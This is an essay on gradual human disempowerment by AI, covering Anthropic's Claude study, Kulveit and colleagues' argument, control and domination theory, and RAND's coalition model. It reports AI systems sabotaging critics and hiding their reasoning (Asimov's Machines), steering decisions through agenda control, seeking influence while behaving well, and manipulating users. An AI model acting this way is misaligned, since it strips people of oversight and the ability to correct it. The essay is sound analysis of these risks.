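The largest study of chatbots as advisers comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. In the study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill is different, because someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS can still judge and act for themselves.

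A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. A severe case might be a chatbot confirming a user's delusion, or a user relying on it for moral judgments or for decisions throughout their life. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

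| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. In most of the worrying cases, the user asked for a verdict or a script and the chatbot provided it.

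Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, and to have taken an action that conflicted with their values in 0.018%, or about 270. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may not return to the conversation to mention it.

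In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted judgments that weren't their own. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect these harms would therefore miss some of the people it had misled most.

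Training on such ratings could in principle make chatbots worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and helps to train chatbots. When they used it to choose among answers to 360 difficult prompts, the share of disempowering answers did not substantially change. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it also means the usual training signal doesn't correct the problem.

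Severe reliance, in which users appeared unable to get through the day without Claude, occurred in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the other users had some human support, which Claude supplemented more than it replaced.

The severe rates are less certain than they look. The classifier agreed with human raters to within one severity level in over 95% of cases, but that counts a moderate case rated "severe" as agreement. For actions, moderate cases are about 50 times as common as severe ones, so if the classifier wrongly moved 2% of them up a level, those mistakes would account for the whole severe rate. The study also covers only one company's chatbot and analyses each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person's reliance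 grows over months. In the rated sample, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may reflect a change in who gave ratings or in what users were willing to discuss.

### The comparison with print and broadcasting

Earlier technologies also changed who could influence culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes the view of Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models are a cultural technology like printing, markets or bureaucracies, because they summarise and reorganise what people have already produced. Printing helped standardise written language, and broadcasting let a few speakers reach millions. Recommendation systems selected what people saw long before chatbots did. If societies adapted to these, they may adapt to AI.

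Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies still needed people to create culture and pass it on. A printing press can't write a pamphlet, and a recommendation system can't film a video. This reply is good on production but weaker on selection, since recommendation systems already select material without an editor. Still, someone had to want to make each video they promoted, and someone else had to want to watch it.

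Chatbots also differ from newspapers because their conversations are usually private. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same article, so a critic can quote it and a rival can answer it. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, and usually nobody else reads it. Outsiders therefore have less chance to correct bad advice, though a user can always show it to a friend.

Most AI culture in 2026 still depends on people. They prompt and upload the songs, and the models learned from human work. *Technohybridism* (2026) treats machine language as a new source of variation that people and institutions still select from. AI in this role resembles the printing press, however much it produces.

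The resemblance ends when machines also become the audience. If shoppers send AI agents to compare products, sellers will write for the agents. If those agents had the preference in product descriptions that Laurito and colleagues found, sellers would have good reason to adopt a style that most people like less, and shoppers who never read the descriptions would see nothing to object to.

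## How losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce each other

People who lose influence in one part of society can often use their influence in another to regain it. Workers whose pay falls can vote for higher taxes on their employers, and parents who dislike what an app shows their children can campaign for a law against it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such corrections would keep working, because AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time. Their argument has six claims, none of which requires an AI system to seize power or disobey anyone.

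| | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees it | Empirical |
| 2 | People keep them that way deliberately, for instance by voting, and also because these systems need human labour and thought | Empirical |
| 3 | If the systems need people less, people will have less influence over them by either route | Conditional |
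| 4 | Where the systems already reward harm to people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Conditional |
| 5 | The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse | Empirical |
| 6 | If the systems drift away from human interests, especially together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes | Conditional, and carries the conclusion |

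The conditional claims describe what would happen if AI widely replaced people, so the argument also depends on the prediction that it will. Kulveit and colleagues base that prediction on competition between firms and between states.

Every known society has needed people, so it is hard to test how far societies serve people because of that need. Retired people offer a partial test. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and are wary of cutting them. People can evidently keep political influence without working, at least in a state that depends on other people's work.

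The sixth claim supports the conclusion only if the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues expect permanence mainly because losing influence in the economy, culture or the state would weaken people's influence in the other two. If elections still worked, voters could repair the damage from falling wages.

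The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar argument six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected machine learning to make people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. A police force might ask AI to reduce reported crime, for example, and the AI could do so by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them. People would notice the early failures and choose better measures, until the system became too complex for them to correct. He also feared a sudden failure, in which AI systems that seek influence would behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once.

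Christiano presented both as dangers if researchers fail to make AI do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose influence even if researchers succeed, because each AI system could faithfully follow instructions from institutions that have stopped serving people.

### Why states have needed their citizens

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues, who draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need made rulers more responsive. A state has a reason to build schools if it wants skilled workers, and to grant soldiers political rights if it wants them motivated. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, which invested in education under authoritarian rule and became democracies about two generations later. Dictators also need people to staff the police and army, and those people can refuse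 an order or join a coup.

AI could reduce the state's need for taxes on work. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from such taxes. A strike that stops half of all work then costs it 40% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and taxes on work supply only 5% of revenue, the same strike costs the government 2.5%.

AI could also replace police and soldiers. Machines fully controlled by their commanders would carry out orders that a person might refuse on grounds of conscience, and with good enough surveillance a government could prevent protests from forming. Developers might partly restore this check by training military AI to refuse unlawful orders, but a government that wanted obedience would have little reason to buy such systems.

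If AI drafts and interprets legislation, the rules may become so complex that citizens can't use them without AI of their own.

Governments have strong reasons to adopt these systems anyway. A country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals, and AI is cheaper than a civil service and doesn't take bribes. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early results to look good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. Citizens might therefore have little to complain about while their complaints could still influence the government.

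### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get their revenue largely from sources other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Such a government can tax its citizens lightly, which gives them less reason to demand a say, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and expect revenue from AI to weaken governments' interest in their citizens in the same way. The comparison matters because the argument has few other real cases to support it. A reader who commented on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues asked for more concrete evidence and mentioned rentier states as one of the few examples the paper gave.

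Norway and Botswana are exceptions to this pattern, so resource money evidently doesn't force a government to ignore its citizens. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas, yet it is one of the world's most stable democracies. One likely reason is that it had had universal suffrage for more than 50 years when drillers found a major North Sea oil field in 1969, so voters could already influence how the state used the money. But timing seems to be only part of the explanation, because Botswana had only just become independent when geologists found large diamond deposits there, and it has held regular elections ever since.

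However, Norway is weaker evidence about AI than about oil. Oil added to the Norwegian state's income, but the state still needs teachers, engineers and soldiers, and most adults still pay tax on their wages. Even the least democratic oil states rely on human officials and police. AI could replace these workers too, and so make a government less dependent on its citizens than oil ever has.

The Gulf monarchies may be a better guide to the milder outcome. Several give their citizens generous public services and well-paid government jobs but little political power, which resembles relative disempowerment. None of these countries shows what a state would do if it didn't need people at all. Norway suggests, though, that people are more likely to keep control if they already have it when the new money arrives.

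### A loop from profits to weaker rules

Whether these losses reinforce one another is easiest to judge by looking at a single case. Suppose the law requires a human assessor to review every insurance claim a company refuses.

1. An insurer replaces most of its other staff with AI, and its profits rise.
2. It spends part of the extra profit on lobbying, and on advertisements that promise faster decisions without human delay.
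3. The government drops the requirement. Even politicians who never met a lobbyist have a reason to agree, because the insurer brings prosperity to their districts and a neighbouring country has already dropped its own rule.
4. The insurer replaces its assessors, and its rivals follow to keep their prices competitive. Profits rise again, while the assessors' union loses the members and money it would need to oppose the next change.

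Each step has precedents. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. They add that AI companies already have a financial interest in opposing some regulation, and that companies with large investments in advanced AI own most of the biggest social media sites. But many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places, so an industry can lose such influence even after decades of success.

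Whether the losses keep growing depends on how strong the links between them are. Suppose replacing 100 workers raises profits by £5 million, companies spend 4% of that (£200,000) on political influence, and every £1 million spent this way weakens the rules enough for them to replace another 250 workers. The first 100 lost jobs then lead to 50 more, those to 25, and so on, for a total of 200. If £1 million instead leads to 600 replacements, the first 100 lost jobs lead to 120 more, those to 144, and the losses grow until no jobs are left to replace. Companies lobby successfully in both cases, so evidence of successful lobbying is not enough to show that people will lose control. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

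People could use the state to interrupt the process, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may only move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, it no longer needs those people's taxes but they need its payments, which in Emerson's terms gives it power over them. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI by regulating what they see also gains influence over what they believe. Giving voters more direct control could weaken that influence, but it would also make it easier for anyone who can sway voters to change policy.

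*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because people's values determine how they govern the state, and the state sets the rules for the economy. Values do have this influence, but that doesn't show that the process starts with them. The influences form a loop, so a change in the economy, culture or the state eventually affects the other two. An insurer's profits, for example, can change people's values as well as be changed by them.

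### Owners, voters and their AI advisers

An obvious reply is that capable AI would help people as well as institutions. Shareholders could tell their AI to protect their interests, and voters could ask theirs which policies would leave them powerless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated but expects some group of people to keep it. If people still have far more money than AI systems, they will decide which culture is worth producing. People exploited by AI will visibly do badly and lose status to those who use it well.

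This reply gives a reason to think humanity as a whole is less likely to lose power, but it offers little reassurance to people who own no shares. Its claim about visible failure is also doubtful, since the ratings in Anthropic's study of Claude conversations suggest that people don't always recognise when a chatbot has misled them.

Owners may lose influence too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that property doesn't preserve influence when the rest of the economy grows much faster. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many stayed rich.

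A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* identifies the central disagreement as whether people might lose power because most of them would have no AI that truly represented them, or might lose it even if everyone had one. In the first case, the remedy is to give everyone such an AI, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing "AI delegates" for this purpose. The second case is harder to believe, since an AI that served its user well would surely warn them that they were losing control.

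Leaders who have been warned of the risk still face competition. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours illustrates the argument of Kulveit and colleagues with a company board that rejects its AI's advice and sees the share price collapse, because the AI had the better strategy. A director or minister who is alone in acting on a warning may lose the job to someone who ignores it.

Voters who act together are in a better position, because if most of them believe the warning, they can impose the same limit on every company in the country, so no company loses business to a domestic rival by obeying. Honest AI advisers would make such an agreement much easier to reach. They are a good answer to the argument as long as elections still decide policy and enough countries act together. Advisers help much less if they all come from companies that profit from replacing people. Christiano imagined investors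 whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they are having an impact on the world.

People might also fight to keep their formal powers. *Also very rough response* compares them with European kings. Louis XVI of France defied his assembly and was executed, after which British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully and kept their royal residence. By analogy, AI would first have to take some countries by force, which would be an ordinary takeover. That may be right about the final step. But the British monarch still formally approves every law, so people can keep a formal power long after others have begun making the real decisions.

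### Slow institutions and organised resistance

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. AI may speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must still go through years of clinical trials. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two of the same researchers, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species.

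Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a problem and respond. It doesn't refute the argument, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities and describes a process that could take 10 years or 50. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues mention include regulation, professional norms and political opposition. The insurer pays lobbyists to remove these same obstacles, so they can't be treated as fixed, and Kapoor and colleagues don't treat them that way. They consider institutions an important source of stability but want serious reforms, partly because blocking a useful technology also does harm.

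Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence don't specify how society would react. They include feedback that strengthens the trend but leave out feedback that opposes it, such as people organising against their own decline. Jedlička lists several missing mechanisms. People act on what they believe about AI, even if the belief is wrong, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. Those who lose from a new technology form movements, and those who depend on it form rival ones. Countries also differ, so the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy could lead to different results.

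This objection has some historical support. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Fear of advanced AI could provoke a political upheaval that redirects its development before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity".

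In the example where 100 lost jobs lead to 120 more, resistance could stop the losses from growing. If the first 100 losses anger enough voters to save 80 of the next 120 jobs, only 40 more are lost. If each later round shrinks at the same rate, the total levels off at about 167. A scenario that leaves out resistance therefore can't show that the loss of influence would be permanent or worldwide.

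But resistance can fail, and the Luddites and Swing rioters had little lasting effect on the spread of machines. If employers no longer need workers and governments no longer need soldiers, people will have lost much of their power to resist by the time they most need it. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment and doesn't offer his mechanisms as a predictive model. His critique gives good reason to expect conflict, but the outcome may depend on whether people resist while they still have that power.

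### Where remedies would cut the loop

A token is a small unit of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge customers by the number of tokens a model processes. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing these sales at a percentage of the price, for example 10%. Governments would collect the tax where the customer is, so countries without an AI industry would also receive money.

This tax would do little to slow the replacement of workers. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would apply it only to final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another. The insurer would therefore pay no token tax on the AI that replaced its assessors. The tax would instead make up for revenue that governments lose when people stop earning wages.

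That revenue could pay for pensions and hospitals, but it could also make the government more like an oil state. Unlike revenue from oil exports, though, a tax on what people buy gives the government a reason to care whether they can afford to buy anything. This incentive is weaker if most people's spending money comes from the government.

The token tax would also be hard to collect. AI companies could under-report their tokens, and researchers have no reliable way to check the count from outside. Irwin and colleagues suggest charging a standard rate in doubtful cases, a method they say Norway uses against tax evasion, and inspecting the model as a last resort. Firms that run models on their own computers might escape the tax altogether. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, so Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries adopt the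 tax together.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes "firewalls" between the economy, politics and culture, including restrictions on corporate political speech. In the paper's simulation, standard safeguards delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These figures reflect the simulation's assumptions and are not a forecast, but the firewalls make sense without them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and measuring how much AI decides, which a later section discusses.

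| Remedy | Link it would weaken | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | From lost wages to lost public revenue | Exempts the businesses that replace workers |
| Limits on corporate political speech | From profits to political influence | Companies will lobby against the limits |
| Required human oversight | From AI's advantages to further replacement | Firms and countries gain by avoiding it |
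| AI delegates for citizens | From corporate persuasion to public consent | Citizens must be able to trust whoever builds them |

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit reduces output, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that is alone in accepting the loss may fall behind countries whose citizens have less power. They conclude that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

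A remedy can be useful without stopping replacement completely, though, as long as it keeps each round of losses smaller than the one before. Several modest measures can achieve this together. If companies cut the share of profits they spend on political influence by a fifth, and each pound they spent had a fifth less effect, 100 lost jobs would lead to about 77 more instead of 120. Such measures would be easiest to pass early, while the companies that oppose them have less money and the voters who support them still have jobs and can go on strike.

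## Whether dependence amounts to loss of control

Laws like these can help only if people still have enough control to pass and enforce them. A short argument suggests that anyone who truly depends on AI has already lost it:

1. People depend on AI.
2. They can't stop using it at a bearable cost.
3. Whoever can't stop using a system doesn't control it.
4. So people have lost control.

Kaczynski similarly inferred that if people could not switch the machines off, they would have to accept all the machines' decisions.

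The claims about dependence and cost are true of some people and some systems. A firm whose agents wrote all its software may be unable to do without agents, but nobody has shown the same for a whole country. The claims also don't apply equally to everyone. A hospital may be unable to leave its AI supplier, while the supplier could easily do without the hospital. But both claims could become true of most people if AI keeps spreading, so the argument depends on whether being unable to leave a system amounts to losing control.

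Depending on a system that can't safely be given up doesn't necessarily mean losing control. Someone with a pacemaker can't safely give it up, yet they have more control over their life with it than without it. The argument that dependence amounts to loss of control also confuses control of a system with control in general, since most patients can't adjust their own pacemaker and don't need to.

### Setting goals and reaching them

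*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, rather than their ability to make an AI do particular things. Wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as control, because it would rise anyway, and neither does winning the lottery, because that is luck. A delivery company controls its deliveries if the parcels reliably arrive on time, even though it doesn't decide how its drivers take each corner. People could similarly keep control of their food supply or their laws without directing every AI system involved.

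Control in this sense has four conditions. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans, which the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And the parts of the system must pursue goals compatible with those of the whole.

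A city can depend completely on AI and still meet all these conditions. Suppose an AI system runs the water supply, and no engineer could work the pumps and valves by hand. The council sets the water's price and pressure and can change them. Inspectors test the water themselves, and engineers can order the AI to close a pipe. The reservoirs hold enough for a dry summer, and the contractor loses money if the water is dirty. Returning to manual operation would be ruinous, but the city has as much control over its water as it had before it used AI.

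Any one of the conditions could fail while the dependence stayed the same. A twenty-year contract that fixed the price and pressure would stop the council from changing its goals. If the council dismissed its inspectors and relied on the AI's own reports, it might not notice contamination for months. If the reservoirs were too small, the taps would run dry in a drought even if the AI followed every instruction. And if the contractor earned more by supplying a factory than by supplying homes, the AI might serve the contractor's goal at the council's expense.

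Real failures are harder to classify. The Dutch government used automated systems to monitor welfare benefits with little human involvement. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, this led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Chin and colleagues treat such wrongful flagging as a conflict between the system's goals and those of the state that used it. It could equally count as a broken loop, since few officials stood between a false alarm and an accusation. Who lost control also depends on the level considered. The families suffered badly and the state failed in its aim of finding real fraud, but the country could still hold its government responsible. Chin and colleagues therefore insist that any claim about lost control should specify who lost it and at what level.

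Dependence on AI is not sufficient for losing control, and it isn't necessary either, because AI can also take control away from people who don't depend on it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. A journal's editors may never use AI and still receive more machine-written papers than they can check. They lose control because they can't keep up, even though no AI system gains control.

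Putting a person in charge of the system may not restore control. If a process is too complex for its overseer, Chin and colleagues expect the overseer to freeze. Lack of time can have the same effect. An official who must approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Tighter rules for the AI can help, but they also make it less able to handle surprises. For example, an AI forbidden to lower the water pressure can't isolate a burst pipe.

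The definition shows what to check, but it is hard to apply to people whose goals have changed to suit the system. The people in Forster's story want what the Machine provides and, until it fails, they get it. Chin and colleagues would count some such changes as failures, for instance when online videos gradually radicalise someone who then leaves a job to join an extremist group. But someone has to judge that the new goals are worse, and the person who holds them may disagree. The definition also doesn't settle whether people are in control if someone else could overrule them but chooses not to.

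### Depending on someone's goodwill

Suppose the water contractor could cut off the city whenever it liked but never does. The council sets its goals and reaches them every year. The city is still unfree on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition of domination, which says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can ignore the interests and opinions of those it affects. People who are treated well can still be dominated, because the good treatment can end whenever the powerful party changes its mind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, discusses Pettit's example of a rider who lets a bridled horse go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider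 still holds the reins.

Pettit's view nevertheless allows deep dependence without domination. Citizens can't opt out of their country's laws, but the laws don't dominate them if they can challenge a decision in public and remove a government that won't listen. This suggests a far more plausible version of the argument's third premise, that people don't control a system if they can neither stop using it nor effectively contest its decisions. This version needs evidence that people can't contest the decisions, which dependence alone doesn't provide. Difficulty leaving does make contesting them harder, since a supplier often listens only because its customers might leave.

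Sparrow applies Pettit's view to a superintelligent AI that is friendly to humans. By assumption, such an AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so people would live like the pets of a kind owner. They would be free only if the AI were incapable of acting against their interests, because an AI that never wanted to harm them would still be able to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with such a limit. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce superintelligence.

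*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already infringes this kind of freedom by subjecting its users to arbitrary power. In most present cases a company holds that power and can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight without asking anyone. How far this dominates users depends on their alternatives. The company's power matters little to someone who can switch to another chatbot, but much more to someone whose welfare payments depend on a system they can't challenge.

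Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. No one could overthrow God either, so anyone who accepts the argument should also hope that God doesn't exist. People who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject one of the argument's premises. Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* reports Luck's conclusion that a loss of freedom need not be bad if the right kind of agent causes it. Such an agent would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping enough power to interfere for the right reasons.

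This is a good objection to the claim that domination is always bad, but a weaker reason to accept domination by an AI. The philosophers Luck draws on treat God's perfect goodness as part of the concept of God, whereas engineers would have to establish an AI's goodness by testing it. If they got it wrong, people could not correct the mistake.

### Three ways to lose power

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) separates three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. The paper separates them because someone can be free of domination and still unable to live well, or live well and have no say in where society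 is going.

Power over people is not always domination. In Bales's example, a basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but with their consent and for their benefit. An AI could incapacitate people without giving them orders, by taking resources they need. Humanity could also be disenfranchised while living comfortably. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way.

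Bales also says it is a mistake to infer from AI's growing power that humans will become powerless. When one party gains illegitimate power *over* another, the other necessarily loses, but a party can gain power *to* do things without anyone else losing. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and also leave many other people healthier and more capable. An AI that becomes better at running hospitals can likewise give their patients more power to live as they choose.

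AI systems might still use such abilities to control people, but Bales thinks their reasons to do so depend on how capable they are. Weak systems couldn't overpower people, and very strong ones would have little to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Systems in between have the strongest motive, but even for them trade might be easier than force. Radical disempowerment is most plausible if AI systems are far more capable than people and have goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. Bales considers the existing arguments for this speculative.

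In these terms, a society that depends on AI is vulnerable to incapacitation. A city that can't run its water supply without AI will be in serious trouble if the AI stops, but until then its residents may be able to do more than ever.

### A well-run world nobody can overrule

In Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in *I, Robot*, people have lost power but kept their comforts. Machines run the world economy and, according to Deseret News (2026), have eliminated shortages, famine and unemployment. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* notes that one senior official sees his own job as mainly administrative.

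Small faults then appear. A steel company produces too much, and a canal falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the world Co-ordinator, suspects that powerful men who resent the Machines are ignoring their instructions, and plans to outlaw the society to which they belong. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that this won't work, because the Machines adjust their instructions to allow for disobedience. If 90,000 tonnes of steel were needed and a director always cut the Machine's figure by a tenth, it would recommend 100,000. Calvin believes that the Machines are causing the faults themselves, so that the men who threaten them lose their positions. She thinks they work for humanity as a whole and have concluded that their own destruction would harm it.

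Humanity has lost control of its future by Chin and colleagues' definition, even though almost everything works. The loop of sensing, deciding and acting works better than ever, but the Machines control it and treat human objections as disturbances to correct. People have peace and plenty but couldn't choose a different goal. Calvin suggests that a farming society with fewer people might be happier. If so, the Machines would bring it about, and would prefer not to tell anyone.

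The story contains plenty of disenfranchisement but hardly any incapacitation, since even the men who lose their posts can still earn a living. Whether it contains domination depends on what makes power illegitimate. Bales mentions a view on which using power over people for their benefit doesn't dominate them, and the Machines might pass that test. The Machines clearly fail Pettit's test, because people can't contest decisions they don't know about. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the faults, it answers that the matter "admits of no explanation".

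In the story, people lose control because the Machines anticipate every attempt to overrule them, not because people depend on them. Giving up the Machines would be harmful, since Byerley expects the world's regions to return to fighting one another. But if the Machines were just as indispensable and changed their goals after a vote, humanity would still be in charge.

Calvin admits that her account is a guess. Byerley can't test it, because ordinary disobedience by stubborn managers would produce the same failures. When he objects that humanity has lost its say in its future, she answers that it never had any.

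*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, much as Calvin does, that people are selfish and incompetent enough that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase their effective control. This can be true. A city that gets clean water more reliably after hiring an AI is better at reaching its goals. But the city keeps this added control only while it can change the AI's instructions or replace it, and Asimov's characters can do neither.

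### Counting who is needed for a decision

Byerley would have benefited from a measure of how much people still decide. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes one for group decisions. Its model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

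The model centres on decisive coalitions, a concept that *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) traces to the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls a set of voters decisive if the whole group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in that set does. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

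Suppose five people sit on a city council that decides by majority. Any three of them can settle a question, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the council has ten minimal coalitions. All ten are entirely human. The table shows what happens when AI systems take some of the seats:

| Council | All human | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
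| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

With two AI members, humans still hold 60% of the seats, but only one of the ten minimal coalitions is all human, so humans can now decide without an AI's vote only if all three agree. The number and size of the minimal coalitions are the same as before, so those measures alone would not reveal the shift.

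The count can also mislead if the AIs don't vote independently. If the mayor is one of the three humans and both AIs always vote as the mayor instructs, the mayor alone controls a majority. In social choice theory, a decisive coalition of one person is a dictator. One human has then taken power from the others, though a table of human and AI seats would make it look as if humans had lost power to machines.

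Moon and Boudreaux call the process by which AI systems gain decision-making power "AI enfranchisement". They use "human disenfranchisement" to mean a fall in the number of humans in decision-making roles, a narrower meaning than Bales gives "disenfranchisement". If the council shrank from five humans to three because software did the rest of the work, it would have three minimal coalitions instead of ten. All three coalitions would still consist of humans, but fewer people would share the power.

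AI can also gain influence through agenda control, by choosing which options people see. For example, the council might again have five human members, who must decide whether to spend some money on a school, a clinic or a road. Two members prefer the school, then the clinic, then the road. Two prefer the clinic, then the road, then the school. The last prefers the road, then the school, then the clinic. In votes between two options, the school beats the clinic by 3 to 2, the clinic beats the road by 4 to 1, and the road beats the school by 3 to 2.

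An AI that draws up a shortlist of two can therefore get any result it wants. It can get the school chosen by pairing it with the clinic, the clinic by pairing it with the road, or the road by pairing it with the school. It doesn't need a vote or a lie to do this. All ten minimal coalitions in the final vote still consist only of humans, so counting them wouldn't reveal the AI's influence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. The council could protect itself by letting any member add an option and deciding the order of votes itself.

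The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Nobody can then settle anything without all of its members, and if "every choice" includes the rules for making decisions, outsiders can't vote themselves back in. But the coalition can include everyone, as in a council that requires unanimity, where the only minimal coalition is the whole council. The end state is a loss of human control only if the coalition consists of AIs, though most people also lose control if it consists of a few humans.

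Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. The AIs would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complex and expensive. Only the last two are forms of dependence. If the AIs refused to return power, they could keep people out of it even if people had kept all their skills.

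Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing how AI systems affect human decision-making, as developers already test for capabilities and safety. They want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations track who belongs to their decisive coalitions over time and check whether they could restore human decision-making. The minimum levels would be the easiest to evade, because a council could meet any quota of human members while an AI wrote every shortlist it chose from.

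RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess new models. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks one system covers. Override rates could fall because the AI has improved or because people have stopped checking. An auditor could tell the difference by planting errors. If staff override 2% of recommendations but miss nine out of ten planted errors, the low rate reflects inattention.

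### What people still direct

AI companies are a useful place to look for these changes because they use their own systems heavily. OpenAI estimates that agents working alone in October 2026 still completed fewer than half of its research tasks that would take a person two to eight hours.

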